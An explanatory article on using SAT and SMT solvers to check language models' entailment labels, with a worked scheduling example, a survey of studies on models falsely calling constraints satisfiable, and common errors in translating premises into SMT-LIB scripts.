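# Checking language-model entailment labels with SAT and SMT solvers

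## What the three labels mean and what a solver can decide

A set of premises entails a statement when the statement is true in every situation in which all the premises are true. Users of language models often ask about entailment, usually without using the word, when they paste in a contract, a list of scheduling constraints or a leave policy and ask whether something follows from it. A model can answer fluently and still be wrong. If someone translates the premises and the statement into propositional logic (true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if") or linear arithmetic (sums and comparisons of numbers), a program called a solver can answer the question by exact methods and expose the model's mistake. Amazon Web Services (AWS) already sells such a check for chatbot answers, and its *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* explains how to read the results.

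### The labels, and a small example

The premises are the sentences that the model must take as true, and the statement is the sentence that it labels. "Entailed" means that the premises force the statement to be true, "contradicted" that they force it to be false, and "unknown" that they allow either. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) uses these three labels for questions about scheduling, access control and diagnosis. Other researchers call them "true", "false" and "uncertain", or "proved", "disproved" and "unknown".

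Suppose that two meetings take place on one day, each starting on the hour. The first starts at a and the second at b, and r stands for "the projector is broken". There are four premises:

- P1: a ≥ 9
- P2: b ≥ a + 2
- P3: b ≤ 12
- P4: if r, then a ≥ 11

P2 and P3 together give a + 2 ≤ b ≤ 12, so the first meeting starts at 10 at the latest. By P1 it starts at 9 at the earliest. If a = 9, then b is 11 or 12; if a = 10, then b can only be 12. In each of these schedules a is below 11, so P4 rules out a broken projector. Out of all the ways to give a, b and r a value (logicians call each way an assignment), only three make the premises true:

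| Assignment | q1: b ≥ 11 | q2: a ≥ 11 | q3: r | q4: a = 9 | q5: a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 9, b = 11, r false | true | false | false | true | false |
| a = 9, b = 12, r false | true | false | false | true | false |
| a = 10, b = 12, r false | true | false | false | false | true |
| Correct label | entailed | contradicted | contradicted | unknown | unknown |

Each label can also be justified by a short argument. For q1, P1 and P2 alone give b ≥ 9 + 2 = 11. For q2, a first meeting at 11 or later would push the second to 13 or later, violating P3. For q3, a broken projector would delay the first meeting to 11, and the second would again start too late. This label is the easiest to get wrong because the projector appears only in the "if" part of P4 and no premise directly states whether it works. For q4 and q5, the argument is a pair of schedules: a = 9 with b = 11 makes q4 true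 and q5 false, and a = 10 with b = 12 makes q4 false and q5 true.

Without the words "on the hour", meetings could start at any time, and a = 9.5 with b = 11.5 would be a fourth kind of schedule. The five labels would stay the same, but "a = 9 or a = 10" would change from entailed to unknown.

### Entailment as a question about satisfiability

Listing assignments works when there are three of them. With forty true-or-false variables there are more than a trillion to go through, so it helps to put the question in the form that solvers accept. A set of formulas is satisfiable if some assignment makes all of them true, and unsatisfiable if none does. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, define the words this way for propositional formulas, and the definition carries over to arithmetic. Write P for the premises and q for the statement. Entailment then reduces to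 unsatisfiability in two lines:

1. P entails q exactly when no assignment makes all of P true and q false.
2. An assignment makes q false exactly when it makes not-q true, so P entails q exactly when P together with not-q is unsatisfiable.

*The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026), the reference document for the solvers' common input language, states the same fact more generally. A formula is valid, meaning true under every interpretation that the background theory allows, exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. Applying this to "if P, then q", whose negation is "P and not-q", gives the second line again.

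Likewise, P contradicts q exactly when P together with q is unsatisfiable. The label "unknown" is correct when P is satisfiable both with q and with not-q. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning*, run these two tests for true-or-false questions, but fully checking a label takes one more query.

The extra query checks whether the premises P can all be true together. If P is unsatisfiable, it stays unsatisfiable when either q or not-q is added, which means that P both entails and contradicts every statement. The three labels are therefore mutually exclusive only when P is satisfiable. Wang and colleagues assume P is satisfiable in the idealized version of their method, where the translation contains no errors. The meeting example doesn't need this assumption, because the schedule a = 9, b = 11 with a working projector satisfies all four premises.

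### Open and closed worlds

All of this depends on an open-world reading, which treats a statement as undetermined if the premises neither entail nor contradict it. Databases and logic programs often use a closed-world reading instead, which counts a statement as false if it does not follow from what is on record. Travellers read a timetable this way when they conclude that there is no train at 9:14 because none is listed.

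*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) presents a widely used set of reasoning puzzles in closed-world and open-world versions. Closed-world answers are True or False, and open-world answers can also be Unknown. One of the paper's systems derives every consequence it can, then looks for the statement and its negation among the results. If it finds neither, the open-world answer is Unknown, while the closed-world answer is False for a positive statement and True for a negative one.

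The choice between a closed-world and an open-world reading can affect a whole chain of reasoning. One puzzle says that Erin is young, that blue people are kind, and that anyone young and not kind is big. These sentences alone don't imply that Erin is blue. A closed-world reader concludes that she is not blue, therefore not kind, and therefore big. Under the open-world reading, it remains unknown whether she is kind and whether she is big.

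A closed-world reading makes the four premises of the meeting example unsatisfiable, although they are satisfiable on their own. The premises do not yield r, so r counts as false, which happens to agree with the correct label. They yield neither a = 9 nor a = 10, so both count as false, but the premises force a to be 9 or 10. Tafjord and colleagues avoid this problem because each rule in their puzzles concludes a definite fact, never "one or the other".

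In everyday language, "if" can also mean "only if". AWS gives an example for its verdict INVALID, which marks an answer that contradicts the policy. The policy grants employees parental leave if they have a year or more of service, and a chatbot tells someone with three months of service that they qualify. The verdict is INVALID, and most people would agree. But as a one-way conditional, the rule leaves open whether other employees get leave. For the answer to contradict it, the rule must mean that *only* employees with at least a year of service get leave, and someone has to write that "only" into the formulas.

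The open-world reading also treats common knowledge as unknown unless a premise supplies it. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes a case with the premises that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry has read *Walden*. The prover returned "Uncertain" for the conclusion that Harry gained knowledge, because no formula recorded that Harry is a person.

### What goes into a solver and what comes out

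A SAT solver decides whether a propositional formula is satisfiable. It usually takes the formula as a list of clauses that must all hold, where a clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables. P4 becomes the single clause "not r, or a ≥ 11". A SAT solver treats "a ≥ 11" as a true-or-false variable, with no link to "b ≤ 12" unless someone adds clauses to provide one. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is the natural tool for the meeting example because it accepts the inequalities as they are, along with a background theory, such as whole-number arithmetic, that fixes the meaning of + and ≥.

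Both kinds of solver have three possible answers. The SAT Competition, the field's regular contest, defines them for SAT solvers in its *Output Format*. A solver prints SATISFIABLE when it has found a satisfying assignment, and it must also print the assignment if the contest asks for it. It prints UNSATISFIABLE when it has a proof that no such assignment exists, and in the main track it must submit the proof for a separate program to check. Otherwise it prints UNKNOWN. SMT solvers return sat, unsat or unknown. Barrett and colleagues define unknown as an inconclusive search, whether because the solver ran out of resources, because its method is incomplete for the formulas, or for some other reason.

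A solver given P together with q4 could return sat with a = 9, b = 11 and r false. This assignment is a witness, which anyone can check by substituting the values into the formulas, without trusting the solver. Given P together with q2, the solver returns unsat. *SMT Solver Outputs*, from the documentation of the SMT solver cvc5, rightly describes this answer as "a quite strong statement". An unsat answer rules out every assignment, so no single example can confirm it.

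After answering "unknown", an SMT solver may still print an assignment on request, but the standard guarantees that the assignment satisfies the formulas only after "sat". A checking program that uses those values without substituting them back into the formulas may mistake an assignment that doesn't satisfy them for a witness.

### The solver as author and the solver as checker

Most of the early work that joined language models to solvers left the answer to the solver. Three systems from 2023 established this approach. In SATLM, by Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), the language model writes the constraints and the SMT solver Z3 solves them. *Logic-LM*, by Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), chooses among four reasoning tools according to the type of problem. LINC, by Olausson and colleagues (2023), sends formulas in first-order logic to a theorem prover. The gains were large where translation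 was easy. With GPT-4 as translator, LINC scored 98.3% on ProofWriter's short synthetic sentences, far above GPT-4 reasoning in words. On FOLIO, whose puzzles experts wrote in more natural English, GPT-4 scored 72.5% with the prover and 75.3% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues continued this work in 2026.

In a checking design, the model answers first. Salla and colleagues have the model label each statement, turn the label into a formula, and then use a solver to check whether that formula is compatible with the premises and the labels already given. Because the model's answer is independent of the solver's, the two can disagree, and a disagreement shows that either the label or the translation is wrong. A system that has only the solver's answer can't make this comparison. However, any weakness in the translation also affects the check,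 which can therefore reject a correct label.

### "Unknown" and "undecided"

The word "unknown" has two meanings here. The label means that the premises allow the statement to be either true or false, while the solver's answer means only that the solver did not reach a decision in that run. From here on, "unknown" refers only to the label, and "undecided" describes any run that times out or returns "unknown".

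An undecided run may turn into sat or unsat with more time, a different solver or a simpler encoding of the same premises. But the correct label for q4 is unknown because q4 is true in one allowed schedule and false in another, so only a change to the premises can change the label. If the organizer adds that the second meeting must start by 11, the only remaining schedule is a = 9 with b = 11, and q4 becomes entailed while q5 becomes contradicted.

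To establish the label "unknown", a checker needs two successful solver runs, one that finds a witness for P with q and one that finds a witness for P with not-q. An undecided run doesn't show that either witness exists.

Some systems report undetermined answers separately from failed checks. Ye and colleagues' system returns AMBIG for a problem with several solutions and ERROR for a timeout or a malformed formula. The question "when does the first meeting start?" would return AMBIG, since 9 and 10 both work. Amazon's checker returns SATISFIABLE for an answer that fits at least one reading of the policy, and its API, as published by AWS, lists TOO_COMPLEX and NO_TRANSLATION as separate results. If a system returns one word for all of these, its users can't tell whether the premises leave the answer open or the check never finished.

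### Who makes the false claim

A false satisfiability claim is a judgement that constraints can all hold together when they cannot. A language model makes one when it answers that the meetings can go ahead with a broken projector. It makes the same claim implicitly when it labels q3 "unknown", because that label is correct only if some schedule allows r to be true, and none does. Zhang and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to label every formula satisfiable, which still earned them high scores on conventional measures.

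A checking system can make a false satisfiability claim even when its solver works correctly. Suppose that the translation drops P3. The solver receives P1, P2, P4 and r, and correctly reports that they are satisfiable, with a = 11 and b = 13 as its witness. The system then wrongly reports that the original premises, including P3, allow a broken projector. Substituting b = 13 into the original P3 would reveal the error. A system can also go wrong with a perfect translation, for instance by treating a timeout as a sign that there is no conflict.

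Salla and colleagues guard against this second source of error with a fallback rule. Their system reports "unknown" when it fails to extract a usable formula or when the solver exceeds its 30-second limit. For the extraction failures, they credit the rule with "preventing false satisfiability judgments". The rule does stop the system from certifying an answer it could not test. But if a run on q2 times out and the system reports "unknown", a reader who takes the label at its exact meaning will believe that the first meeting could start at 11.

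## How language models wrongly claim that constraints can be satisfied

If a model labels q3 "unknown" in the meeting example, a user can ask it for a schedule with a broken projector. The model might offer a = 10, b = 12 and r true. Substituting these values shows that they satisfy P1, P2 and P3 but violate P4, because 10 is too early for a first meeting with a broken projector. A user can find the error the same way after asking directly for a schedule, if the model invents one when none exists.

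### Testing a claim with its witness

For propositional formulas, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, write this test as a short algorithm that goes through the clauses one at a time. Their example has two clauses, "x1 or not x2" and "x2 or x3". Suppose that a model calls the formula satisfiable and offers x1 true, x2 false and x3 false:

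1. In the clause "x1 or not x2", x1 is true. One true part is enough, so the clause holds.
2. In the clause "x2 or x3", x2 is false, and so is x3. No part is true, so the clause fails and the test rejects the assignment.

With x3 changed to true, the second clause also holds, so the assignment passes the test. This proves that the formula is satisfiable. The test also rejects an assignment if the model left out a variable whose value the test needs. Each literal is checked at most once, so the running time grows only in proportion to the length of the formula.

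An assignment that passes the check proves that the formula is satisfiable, but a failure rules out only the assignment that was checked. The formula above is satisfiable even though the first assignment failed.

Nothing comparable exists for the answer "unsatisfiable". Take a puzzle from Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SATBench*, a collection of 2,100 short stories that they generated from propositional formulas. Three musicians choose what to play, under four conditions:

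- Carol performs in rock.
- Bob does not perform in jazz, or Alice does.
- Alice does not perform in jazz.
- Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz.

There are eight ways to assign true and false to "Carol performs in rock", "Bob performs in jazz" and "Alice performs in jazz", and a single argument rules out all eight. Carol performs in rock, so by the last condition Bob performs in jazz. Then by the second condition Alice performs in jazz, which contradicts the third. For larger formulas, the argument usually has to split into cases, each ending in a contradiction.

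A false "satisfiable" is therefore much easier to expose than a false "unsatisfiable" if the model has to provide a witness. How much this helps depends on which error models make more often.

### The bias towards "satisfiable"

Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, the strongest of which was GPT-5, on more than 2,700 formulas. The formulas were in 3-SAT form, where every clause joins exactly three literals (variables or their negations). They used the solver MiniSat to get the correct answers.

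One experiment used random formulas with 75 variables, 320 at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5 clauses per variable. Such formulas are nearly always satisfiable when sparse, because few clauses constrain the variables, and nearly always unsatisfiable when dense. The change comes rather abruptly at about 4.26 clauses per variable, but most of the models kept answering "satisfiable" on both sides of that point. Their accuracy was close to 1 at a density of 3.5 and fell towards 0 at densities of 5.0 and above, so testing them only on sparse formulas would have made them look excellent. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o1 were far more accurate on dense formulas, although o1 leaned somewhat towards "unsatisfiable".

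A model can guess from density whether a formula is satisfiable, without any reasoning, so Zhang and colleagues also collected unsatisfiable formulas with densities of 3.5 to 4.0, where most random formulas are satisfiable. Models recognized a smaller share of these as unsatisfiable as the number of variables grew, with sharp drops from 25 variables on.

The bias toward answering "satisfiable" appears in story puzzles as well as in bare formulas. In the 2025 tests by Wei and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest overall accuracy, 89.4%, but scored only 65.0% on the hard unsatisfiable puzzles, where guessing would score 50%. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, July 2026) reports an even wider gap for two of Meta's models. Llama 3.3 70B was right on 92% of random satisfiable formulas and 27% of random unsatisfiable ones, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 100% and 0%. A third model, Mistral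 Large 3, scored 38% and 2%, but it gave no readable verdict on 58% of the satisfiable formulas, so its scores are weaker evidence of bias.

These random unsatisfiable formulas were easy for a solver. At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose hit a median of 43.5 conflicts on them (dead ends that force it to revise earlier choices), compared with 5,550 on another unsatisfiable family of similar size. Yet all three models did worst or second worst on the random formulas. Verma concludes that how hard a formula is for a solver does not predict how hard it is for a model. This favors running a check, since a solver may need almost no work to decide a formula that the model gets wrong.

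Verma also looked for the opposite error, where a model calls a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Pigeonhole formulas are a standard example of unsatisfiability because they require each pigeon to have its own hole when there are more pigeons than holes. Verma built satisfiable formulas that resemble them, and Llama 3.3 wrongly called 18.8% of these unsatisfiable, compared with 2.1% of random satisfiable formulas of the same size and density. It labeled all five genuine pigeonhole formulas correctly, but its accuracy fell to 6.7% after Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, which doesn't affect satisfiability. At least some of this model's correct "unsatisfiable" answers therefore depended on how the formula was written. Llama 4 was wrong on nearly all of the pigeonhole formulas in either form, so the finding doesn't extend to every model.

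### Scoring pairs of formulas

A model that always answers "satisfiable" scores 50% on a test set that is half satisfiable and half unsatisfiable. Zhang and colleagues designed a stricter measure, the Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR). They made unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable with one small edit each, by flipping a literal, replacing one variable with another or deleting a clause, and used MiniSat to confirm the result. The original and edited formulas have almost the same length and density, so neither feature helps to tell them apart. A pair counts only if the model classifies both formulas correctly.

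For M pairs, let A be 1 when the model calls the satisfiable member satisfiable and 0 otherwise, and let B be 1 when it calls the unsatisfiable member unsatisfiable and 0 otherwise. The rate is the sum of A × B over all pairs, divided by M. Accuracy is the average of the two separate success rates. The difference between the measures is easiest to see for some simple ways of answering:

| Way of answering | Right on satisfiable members | Right on unsatisfiable members | Accuracy | ADR |
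|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfiable" | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A coin toss for each formula | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 on average |
| All satisfiable members right, 60% of the others | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

In the top row, A is always 1 and B is always 0, so every product is 0 even though half of the answers are correct. More generally, the rate cannot exceed the lower of the two success rates, so successes on satisfiable formulas cannot make up for failures on unsatisfiable ones.

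With 25 or more variables, every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy of around 0.5, which looks like guessing. But the models without special training in reasoning typically had an ADR below 0.2, which is lower than random guessing would achieve. A strong preference for one answer produces both results, because the model gets one member of nearly every pair right and the other wrong.

GPT-5 had an ADR of 0.79 at 25 variables and 0.35 at 50. The 0.35 deserves little weight because only about 20% of the runs at 50 variables finished before the time limit. A pair needs two finished runs, so at most about 20% of all pairs could have counted as correct. The 0.35 must therefore be a share of only the pairs that finished, which may well have been easier.

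Performance also depends on the form of the question. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the pairs as vertex-cover problems, which ask whether a given number of points in a network can touch all of its links. The correct answers stayed the same, but GPT-5's ADR for the 25-variable pairs dropped from 0.79 to around 0.27, roughly the level of random guessing. When they limited clauses to two literals, which makes satisfiability much easier to decide, GPT-5 still did well on pairs with up to 50 variables, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 failed on almost all pairs with more than 10.

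### Trying assignments where a contradiction is needed

In *The Tell-Tale Trace* (August 2026), Sourav and Balwani examined what models write before wrongly answering "satisfiable". They tested five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and compared results at difficulty levels that were neither trivial nor hopeless for each model. Llama3-70B scored 0.526 on satisfiable formulas and 0.159 on unsatisfiable ones, and 80.0% of its completions on the unsatisfiable formulas contained the false claim that a satisfying assignment existed.

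This gap is more striking because Llama3-70B did better on the satisfiable formulas even though Sourav and Balwani marked those more strictly. They credited a "satisfiable" answer only if the model also supplied an assignment that passed the witness test, but they accepted "unsatisfiable" without examining the argument. The two Qwen3 models in the study, from Alibaba, solved nearly all of the unsatisfiable formulas, so not all language models, or even all small ones, share the bias.

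To find where the reasoning went wrong, Sourav and Balwani sorted its sentences by function, such as proposing values, checking clauses or looking for a contradiction. In texts that ended in a false "satisfiable", the model checked candidate assignments more and derived contradictions less than in texts that ended in a correct "unsatisfiable". In the musicians puzzle, this would mean trying line-ups for Alice, Bob and Carol until one looks acceptable, instead of following the conditions until they contradict each other. If the formula is unsatisfiable, such a search can end in "satisfiable" only if the model overlooks a broken clause.

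After Sourav and Balwani removed the features related to the final answer, a score based on the rest still separated wrong texts from right ones fairly well for Llama3-70B (0.795, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This suggests that the comparison picks up more than the answer's wording. When they used only the sentences before the answer, separation fell to 0.570. The pattern therefore helps explain a failure afterwards but is of little use for predicting one while the model is still working.

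Sourav and Balwani then tried to change the procedure. They gave Llama3-70B a prompt that told it to:

1. pick a heavily constrained variable, or a few of them;
2. split into cases, such as true and false;
3. follow the forced consequences in each case;
4. look for a clause that can no longer hold;
5. answer "satisfiable" only with a complete assignment checked against every clause;
6. answer "unsatisfiable" if every case ends in a contradiction.

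Accuracy rose from 13.3% to 85.0%, and the model corrected 44 of its 52 false "satisfiable" answers. When simply asked to try again more carefully, the model corrected 6 of them, and accuracy was 10.0%. That request was much shorter, so some of the gain may come from the extra detail in the longer one.

A more serious gap in the evidence is that Sourav and Balwani report testing the prompt only on unsatisfiable formulas, which they selected using solver labels, so they give no rate of false "unsatisfiable" answers. The prompt also told the model that the formula "may be UNSAT" and that it should try to prove this. A model that answered "unsatisfiable" every time would have scored 100%. Contradiction-seeking sentences did rise from 6.6% to 11.0% of the reasoning text, but the prompt had asked for them. The experiment shows that the errors can be corrected in cases already known to be wrong.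 A test on both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, using pairs like those of Zhang and colleagues, could show whether the prompt improves judgement or partly replaces one default answer with another.

### Right verdicts with wrong witnesses

A study from February 2026 controlled the structure of the contradiction itself. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, used clauses of two literals, each of which can be read as an "if" sentence: "x or y" says that if x is false, y is true. They built unsatisfiable formulas by arranging such sentences in a loop. A loop of the smallest useful size looks like this:

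- If x, then y.
- If y, then not x.
- If not x, then z.
- If z, then x.

If x is true, the first two sentences imply that it is false, and if x is false, the other two imply that it is true. Es-sebbani and colleagues lengthened the loops to as many as 100 clauses and phrased the clauses as everyday rules about, for example, which rooms are lit or who joins which team.

Llama-3.3-70B answered "satisfiable" on 88.3% of these unsatisfiable instances. The other six models, all trained for reasoning, did so on 10.5% (Qwen3-Next 80B) to 34.0% (QwQ 32B). A model can have a low rate without finding the contradictions. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus claimed satisfiability on only 20.2% of the instances, yet it solved none of those with 50 or more clauses. It often reached the output length limit before giving a usable answer, which the study counts as incorrect. Low accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas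 can therefore result from false claims or missing answers, which a checking system should handle differently.

On satisfiable formulas, Es-sebbani and colleagues scored a model's verdict separately from the assignment it gave to satisfy the formula. In one family of formulas with 50 clauses, Llama-3.3-70B gave the right verdict 93.3% of the time but never produced a valid assignment. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave the right verdict every time and a valid assignment 8.3% of the time. A model strongly biased toward answering "satisfiable" will be right about satisfiable formulas whether or not it can solve them.

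Substituting the model's witness into the formula catches every false claim of "satisfiable", since no assignment satisfies an unsatisfiable formula, but it also rejects many true claims that come with a faulty witness. Changing the verdict to "unsatisfiable" after each failed witness would therefore introduce new errors. A checking system should instead treat the claim as unsupported and pass the formula to a solver.

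### Newer models and longer chains of reasoning

Many of the models above were already old when researchers tested them, and stronger models are better at finding satisfying assignments. In the April 2026 tests by Utsho and colleagues, GPT-5 Pro found satisfying assignments through the sixth level of difficulty, while most of the other models failed from the third level onward. But the task required models to output an assignment, so the tests did not measure how often GPT-5 Pro would recognize that none exists.

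The most recent evidence on false satisfiability claims comes from October 2026. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) gave eight models sets of facts and rules in the logic programming language Prolog and asked whether a query was provable from them. A model that calls a provable query "unprovable" makes a false satisfiability claim, because its answer implies that the facts and rules could all hold while the query is false. These programs contain no negation and can never contradict a query, so "unprovable" here corresponds to the label "unknown".

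The problems ranged in depth from 0 to 22, where depth is the length of the longest chain of rules in the proof. Each depth had 100 provable and 100 unprovable queries. All models did well on short chains. Beyond depth 10, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 answered "unprovable" more and more often, whatever the right answer was. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries. It was right on 91 of the 100 unprovable ones, but it correctly identified the missing fact in its reasoning in only 11% of those cases. GPT-5.5 had the same tendency to a lesser degree and was the most accurate model overall, with 67% at depth 20. An ordinary Prolog interpreter needed half a second for the largest programs.

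These models lost track of a long proof and concluded that there was none, whereas Llama3-70B, as Sourav and Balwani describe, settled on assignments that did not work. Al-Negheimish and colleagues examined GPT-5.5's reasoning summaries and found that it typically started the chain correctly, then declared that a fact or rule was missing when it was in the text. A witness test would be awkward here because the model reports only that it found no proof and gives no assignment to substitute.

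Some of the difficulty came from the length of the programs, which had a median of 62,000 tokens at depth 22, far more than a typical leave policy or meeting schedule. Depth also made the task harder. In a follow-up with four open-weight models, Al-Negheimish and colleagues held text length constant and varied only query depth, and accuracy fell from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68.3% at depth 10. The main experiment also capped most models' output at 64,000 tokens, and a higher cap might have raised the scores. Newer models have come out since the October 2026 measurements, so the depth at which GPT-5.5 began to fail does not establish a limit for language models in general.

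## Translating premises and answers into formulas

In most current systems, a language model translates the premises and the statement into formulas, and it is sometimes the same model whose label is being checked. The solver gives exact answers about the formulas it receives, even if those formulas don't mean the same thing as the original sentences.

### From sentences to a script

A careful translation takes five steps:

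1. List every quantity and every yes-or-no fact that the text mentions, and give each a single name and a short description.
2. Declare the type of each name, such as whole number or true-or-false.
3. Write each premise as a separate formula with its own label.
4. Write the statement once, using only names from the list.
5. Have a program form the negation of the statement.

For the meeting example and the statement q1 ("the second meeting starts at 11 or later"), the result is a short SMT-LIB script:

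```
(set-logic QF_LIA)
(declare-const a Int)    ; start of the first meeting, full hour
(declare-const b Int)    ; start of the second meeting, full hour
(declare-const r Bool)   ; the projector is broken

(assert (! (>= a 9) :named P1))
(assert (! (>= b (+ a 2)) :named P2))
(assert (! (<= b 12) :named P3))
(assert (! (=> r (>= a 11)) :named P4))

(define-fun q1 () Bool (>= b 11))
(assert (! (not q1) :named not-q1))
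(check-sat)
```

The first line sets the logic to linear integer arithmetic. Operators come before their arguments, so `(=> r (>= a 11))` means "if r, then a ≥ 11". The `:named` tags let the solver refer to individual premises later. The solver ignores everything after a semicolon on a line. It returns `unsat`, so the premises entail q1.

The fifth step guards against errors in negating a formula. A model asked for the opposite of "11 or later" might write b ≤ 11 instead of b < 11. The schedule a = 9, b = 11 satisfies that formula and all four premises, so the solver would return sat and an entailed statement would look unknown. A program that puts `not` around the existing formula cannot make this mistake. The same program can turn a model's label into its commitment, the formula that the label asserts: q1 for "entailed", `(not q1)` for "contradicted" and nothing for "unknown".

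The choice of names in the first step limits what the solver can infer. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) discusses the sentence "Every student passed some exam". One translation relates students to exams, another gives each student the single property "passed some exam", and a third adds grades. All three can be correct, but the solver cannot connect the second to a premise about a particular exam. The survey recommends supplying the list of names and their meanings in advance when two translations are to be compared.

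Translation gets harder as documents get longer. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes ARc, the AWS service for checking chatbot answers against a policy. ARc produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules from one 274-page document. It translates a document piece by piece, then merges variables that appear to mean the same thing and renames those that have the same name but different meanings.

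### Clauses, whole numbers or real numbers

Some rules involve no numbers. Suppose the organizer adds: "The meeting moves if, and only if, the projector is broken and there is no spare." A SAT solver needs this as a list of clauses, a form called conjunctive normal form (CNF). In the usual file format, numbers stand for facts, a minus sign negates a fact and 0 ends a clause:

```
c 1 = projector broken, 2 = spare available, 3 = meeting moves
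p cnf 3 3
-1 2 3 0
-3 1 0
-3 -2 0
```

The first clause, "the projector works, or there is a spare, or the meeting moves", encodes the "if" half of the rule, and the other two encode the "only if" half. Without those two, the formula would also allow the meeting to move when the projector works.

Propositional logic is enough when no premise adds or compares quantities. It can also handle numbers within a small range, but this takes many clauses. A SAT encoding of the fact that the first meeting starts at 9, 10, 11 or 12 needs four variables, one clause requiring at least one of them to be true, and six clauses ruling out every pair. The second meeting and each comparison between the two need more clauses. Each extra clause is another chance for a mistake, so an SMT solver is usually the better choice for numbers.

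Whole numbers suit things that come in units, such as people or full hours, and real numbers suit prices and durations. A wrong choice can change a label. Declaring the start times as real numbers would change the label of "a = 9 or a = 10" to unknown, just as leaving out the words "on the hour" would. If a price is more than $3 but less than $5 and the script declares it as a whole number, the solver will wrongly find that the price must be $4.

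Many policies need both integers and real numbers. In an example by An and colleagues, a park charges $50 for admission, reduced to $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can cover up to half of the admission with credit, which they buy in blocks of $5 for $3 each, but using credit caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to the total expense. In the formulas, the number of blocks must be whole, while the dollar amounts can be fractional. A chatbot tells a senior that $35.40 is not enough for a low-season visit. The visit costs $35.75 without credit but $35.34 with three blocks of credit, so $35.40 can be enough. ARc therefore reported that the answer was consistent with the policy but did not follow from it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the answer.

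All of these rules are linear because they multiply a variable only by a fixed number or can be split into cases that do. A rule that multiplies two unknown quantities, such as an hourly rate and a number of hours, is non-linear. ARc accepts such rules, but the meeting script's `QF_LIA` setting excludes them.

### Valid scripts with the wrong meaning

A solver rejects a script with a missing bracket or an undeclared name, but it reports no error for the following six mistakes because each leaves a valid script. The meeting example illustrates all but one of them.

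The translator reverses an implication:

```
; If the projector is broken, the first meeting starts at 11 or later.
(assert (=> (>= a 11) r))
```

No allowed schedule has the first meeting at 11 or later, so this formula never has any effect. The label for "The projector is broken" changes from contradicted to unknown.

The translator writes an inclusive "or" for an exclusive one:

```
; Either Ana or Ben chairs the meeting, but not both.
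(assert (or ana ben))
```

If another premise says that Ana chairs, "Ben chairs" should be contradicted, but this formula leaves it unknown. The correct operator is `xor`.

The translator drops a premise:

```
; The second meeting starts at least two hours after the first.
; (no formula)
```

The second meeting can now start at any hour up to 12, so q1 changes from entailed to unknown.

The translator invents a premise, perhaps assuming that nobody can attend before 10:

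```
; (no such sentence)
(assert (>= a 10))
```

Only the schedule a = 10, b = 12 remains, so "the first meeting starts at 9" changes from unknown to contradicted.

The translator uses two names for one thing:

```
(assert (=> projector-broken (>= a 11)))   ; premise P4
(define-fun q3 () Bool broken-projector)   ; The projector is broken.
```

If the script declares both names, it runs. But no premise mentions `broken-projector`, so q3 changes from contradicted to unknown.

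The translator gets the polarity wrong:

```
; The projector works.
(define-fun q () Bool r)
```

The premises entail that the projector works, but the solver finds the statement contradicted.

Some of these errors change labels in predictable ways. Dropping a premise can only add satisfying assignments, so it can turn "entailed" or "contradicted" into "unknown" but never the reverse. The checking system then wrongly reports a formula as satisfiable. Inventing a premise can only remove satisfying assignments, so it can turn "unknown" into one of the other two labels or make the premises inconsistent. Reversing the statement's polarity swaps "entailed" and "contradicted" and leaves "unknown" unchanged.

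Comparing the final labels with an answer key may not reveal the fault. With P4 reversed, four of the five labels in the meeting example stay correct, and only the one about the projector changes. Brunello and colleagues note that incorrect formulas can also produce correct labels in reasoning datasets.

These mistakes also occur in practice. In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling examined wrong answers from GPT-3.5 that had passed their checks. In one, the model had merged "Gary is nice" and "Gary is kind" into a single property. In another, it had changed "Fiona is quiet" to "Fiona is not quiet". Two had unnecessary constraints.

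### Getting scripts to run

Much of the earlier research dealt with scripts that didn't run. *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs* (Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi, 2024) compared the same models' translations for the SMT solver Z3, the theorem prover Prover9 and the rule engine Pyke. On FOLIO's expert-written puzzles, GPT-4o scored 36.0% with Z3 and 66.5% with Prover9. Only 40% of its Z3 translations ran, compared with 84% for Prover9. Of the translations that ran, about 90% gave the right answer with Z3 and 79% with Prover9. The gap in overall scores therefore came from failed scripts, although the Z3 translations that ran may have been for easier puzzles.

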